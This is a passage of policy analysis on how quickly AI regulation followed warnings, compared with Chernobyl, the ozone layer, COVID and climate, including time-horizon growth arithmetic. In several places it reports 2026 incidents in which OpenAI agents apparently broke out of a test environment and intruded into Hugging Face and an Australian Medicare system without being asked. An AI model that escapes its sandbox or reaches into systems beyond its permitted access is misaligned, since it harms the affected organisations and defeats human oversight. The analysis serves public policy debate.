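Two binding laws on advanced AI were in force before the incidents. The larger is the European Union's AI Act, whose duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025. Developers must document their models and publish a summary of the training data. If training took more than 10^25 operations, the law presumes that the model poses a systemic risk, and the developer must also test it, reduce the risks, keep it secure and report serious incidents. The European Commission gained the power to fine developers in August 2026, and developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on sale in August 2025.

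In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing other parts of the Act, including its rules on high-risk uses such as hiring, by up to 16 months, but it kept the dates for general-purpose models. The part of the Act on advanced AI therefore kept to its timetable better than the other main part, which covers everyday harms.

| Measure | Legal force in December 2026 | First date | Months after the May 2023 statement |
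|---|---|---|---|
| EU duties on general-purpose models | Binding | August 2025 | 26 |
| California's SB 53 | Binding | January 2026 | 31 |
| White House Accord | Voluntary | 31 December 2026 | 43 |
| Australian standards and regulator | None yet | 2027 at the earliest | 43 or more |

Neither law fit the incidents well. The EU Act generally exempts research and testing on models before their release, and the agents in these cases were working inside the companies. SB 53 mostly requires reports of events that caused actual harm, so it may not cover an intrusion that hurt nobody. The vetoed SB 1047 would have covered more near misses, but OpenAI would still have reported them to California's attorney general, not the Australian government.

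### When accidents lead to rules

The political scientist John Kingdon argued in the 1980s that policy changes when a recognised problem, a workable proposal and favourable politics come together. An accident supplies only the recognised problem, and past accidents have led to very different results.

Chernobyl is the best example of visible harm prompting a fast response. The reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, and by late September governments had adopted two binding treaties, one on warning other countries of nuclear accidents and one on helping countries respond to them. The fallout crossed borders, and nobody could doubt its source. The International Atomic Energy Agency already employed people who could draft a treaty, and the Soviet Union was a member. Without such an agency, governments might have spent years deciding where to negotiate.

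But the treaties of 1986 dealt with secrecy and emergencies rather than reactor design. Swedish workers had detected the radiation before Moscow admitted the accident, so a duty to notify was the obvious remedy. Governments did not adopt a general convention on the safety of nuclear power plants until 1994. After the 2011 Fukushima disaster, which received the same maximum severity rating as Chernobyl, they agreed only on a non-binding action plan.

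Governments took longer to protect the ozone layer than people often remember. Two chemists warned in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons, then common in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy it. The Montreal Protocol came 13 years later, but only two years after scientists reported the hole over Antarctica. By then diplomats had already agreed a framework treaty, and DuPont expected to profit from substitutes. Governments signed before scientists had settled what caused the hole, so in that case they did demand less proof once the danger was visible.

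COVID-19 killed millions of people, yet countries took until May 2025 to adopt a pandemic agreement. The United States stayed out, and countries had still not settled the difficult question of how to share dangerous viruses and the benefits of studying them. The pandemic's cause, unlike Chernobyl's, was disputed, and the dispute became part of the rivalry between the United States and China.

Climate disasters have done even less to bring about limits on emissions. *Notes from the other existential risk* lists Hurricane Sandy in 2012, Pakistan's floods in 2022 and the European heatwaves of 2026, none of which led to change in proportion to the problem. The campaigner borrows an explanation from the writer Roman Krznaric, who thinks rapid change requires a crisis, a disruptive movement and ready ideas. Climate policy had many crises and ideas but long lacked a strong movement. These are selected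 examples, and disasters may have helped in slower ways that are hard to trace.

Climate disasters did lead to spending on the damage. Congress approved about $50 billion in relief after Hurricane Sandy but no limit on carbon dioxide. People agree more easily on repairing a flooded city than on changing how a country gets its energy, and a single storm is weak evidence for any one energy policy.

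### Whether the AI incidents shortened the delay

The incidents of 2026 shared some of the conditions that helped governments respond to Chernobyl. OpenAI admitted responsibility, so there was little argument about attribution. An American company's agent had entered an Australian government system, so the problem crossed a border. Legislators also already had draft rules on audits and incident reports. But there was no body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, with both technical staff and the standing to write a treaty, and the American government did not want binding rules.

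The incidents plausibly brought forward Australia's plans and the American accord. They were also one of Amodei's two reasons for calling for a slowdown in September. But they have not yet shortened the policy lag, because no new binding rule has followed. Chernobyl led to two treaties within five months, while the Medicare breach had led only to proposals after the same period, though Australia had known about the breach for only part of that time.

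The rules under discussion also follow the older pattern of governments dealing first with the harm they have just seen. Australia wants companies to notify it faster after one took 83 days to do so. The White House wants controls that stop models from entering systems unexpectedly. Both would help against loss of control more generally, but neither would do much to prevent, for example, the misuse of models to create biological weapons, because no such incident has occurred.

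Relying on visible harm is also difficult because AI accidents can go unnoticed unless a company reports them. People can see a flood whether or not an oil company admits anything, but Australian officials learned of the Medicare breach only when OpenAI told them. A duty to report is valuable partly because it lets later accidents have a political effect, which gives a company that dislikes regulation a reason to resist even this modest rule.

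### Two lags compared in years

The Kyoto Protocol entered into force in 2005, 26 years after the Charney report of 1979. SB 53 took effect 31 months after the heads of the leading AI companies signed the extinction statement. By this measure, AI policy moved about ten times as fast as climate policy.

The comparison makes AI policy look better than it is, because Kyoto limited emissions, whereas SB 53 mostly requires companies to disclose what they do. The UN climate convention, which required its members to report their emissions from March 1994, is a closer match for SB 53. That requirement came nearly 15 years after the Charney report, almost six times as long as SB 53 took. No major government has yet limited how capable an AI model may be, which would be closer to a Kyoto target. The US federal lag had reached 42 months by early December 2026 and had not ended.

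The starting dates are also debatable. For AI, 2023 is a more sensible start than 1951, when, as ABC News mentions, Alan Turing predicted that machines would eventually take control. Counting from 1951 would make the lag 75 years, but Turing was one man speculating about machines that did not exist. The 2023 statement, however, was a single signed sentence, whereas Charney's group had produced a scientific assessment. If the nearest equivalent to that assessment is the first full International AI Safety Report, published in January 2025, SB 53 followed less than a year later.

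Not every rule was a response to the warning. EU governments and legislators had been negotiating the AI Act since 2021 and had discussed duties for general-purpose systems before the warning appeared, so the figure of 26 months makes the European response look quicker than it was.

### The same lags compared with the technology

A lag of 31 months matters more if the regulated technology changes quickly. METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, is a rough measure of that change. If the horizon doubles every d months, it grows by a factor of 2^(L / d) during a lag of L months.

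| Doubling time | Doublings in 31 months | Growth in time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months, METR's original estimate | 4.4 | 22-fold |
| 4 months, close to the pace since 2023 | 7.8 | 215-fold |
| 3.6 months, the latest figure | 8.6 | About 390-fold |

GPT-4, the leading model when the extinction statement appeared, had a horizon of about four minutes. Claude Opus 4.5, which was available when SB 53 took effect, had a horizon of about five hours. The increase between these actual models is 75-fold, or 6.2 doublings, which falls between the first two rows.

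The 390-fold figure shows what a lag of the same length would mean if it started now and the latest pace continued. It does not describe what happened between 2023 and 2026. A law that answered the warnings of 30 November 2026 after 31 months would take effect at the end of June 2029. By then, a horizon of one 40-hour week would have grown to nearly eight years of full-time work. Trends often slow, and nobody has tested a model on tasks of that length, but the calculation shows how little a legislature can assume about the systems its law will cover.

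Carbon dioxide grew far less in the 26 years of the climate lag than AI's time horizon did in 31 months. Its concentration rose from about 337 parts per million in 1979 to about 380 in 2005. That is an increase of 13%, or 0.17 of a doubling, enough for about half a degree of eventual warming by Charney's estimate of 3°C per doubling. The amount people had added to the preindustrial level of 280 parts per million grew more, from 57 to 100 parts per million, or about 75%, but this was still far less than the growth in AI's time horizon.

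California would have needed a law in force 37 days after the statement for the time horizon to grow by only 0.17 of a doubling before the law took effect, at the slowest pace in the table. No legislature could do that for a complicated new subject, so a rule for advanced AI has to be able to change after it passes. The European Commission can adjust the Act's computing threshold without a new law, and SB 1047 would have given a similar power to its Board of Frontier Models. Under SB 53, state officials can recommend new definitions, but legislators have to adopt them.

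### When the shorter lag is worse

A lag also uses up the time available to prevent the harm, so a government that acts much sooner can still be in a worse position if the danger arrives sooner too. Suppose the worst damage from one danger would arrive 100 years after the warning, and a rule takes 26 years. Nearly three-quarters of the time is left. If another danger would arrive after five years and the rule takes 31 months, more than half the time has gone, and only 29 months remain for the rule to work.

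This argument depends on how soon the danger would arrive, which nobody knows for AI. If an AI catastrophe is 50 years away, a 31-month wait is short and may produce a better rule.

Climate delay is also worse in one respect, because much of the carbon dioxide that people emitted between 1979 and 2005 will stay in the air for centuries, and no later treaty removes it. A late AI law can still govern the next model, and developers usually withdraw old models from service within a few years. But if a dangerous model was released for anyone to download, its developer can't take back the copies.

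Another objection is that a more capable model is not necessarily more dangerous. If the chance of a catastrophe was one in a million a year in 2023 and rose in proportion to the horizon, a 22-fold increase would raise it to 22 in a million, which most governments would ignore. Defences may also improve. By the time OpenAI's staff got in touch, Hugging Face had detected and stopped the intrusion and was using open-source AI models to help reconstruct it.

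The objection is right that the 75-fold figure does not mean 75 times the danger. But risk could also grow faster than ability, because some harms become possible only once a model is capable enough. GPT-4 almost certainly could not have broken out of a test environment and into Hugging Face in May 2023. Three years later, models did so during a test, though nobody had asked them to attack the company.
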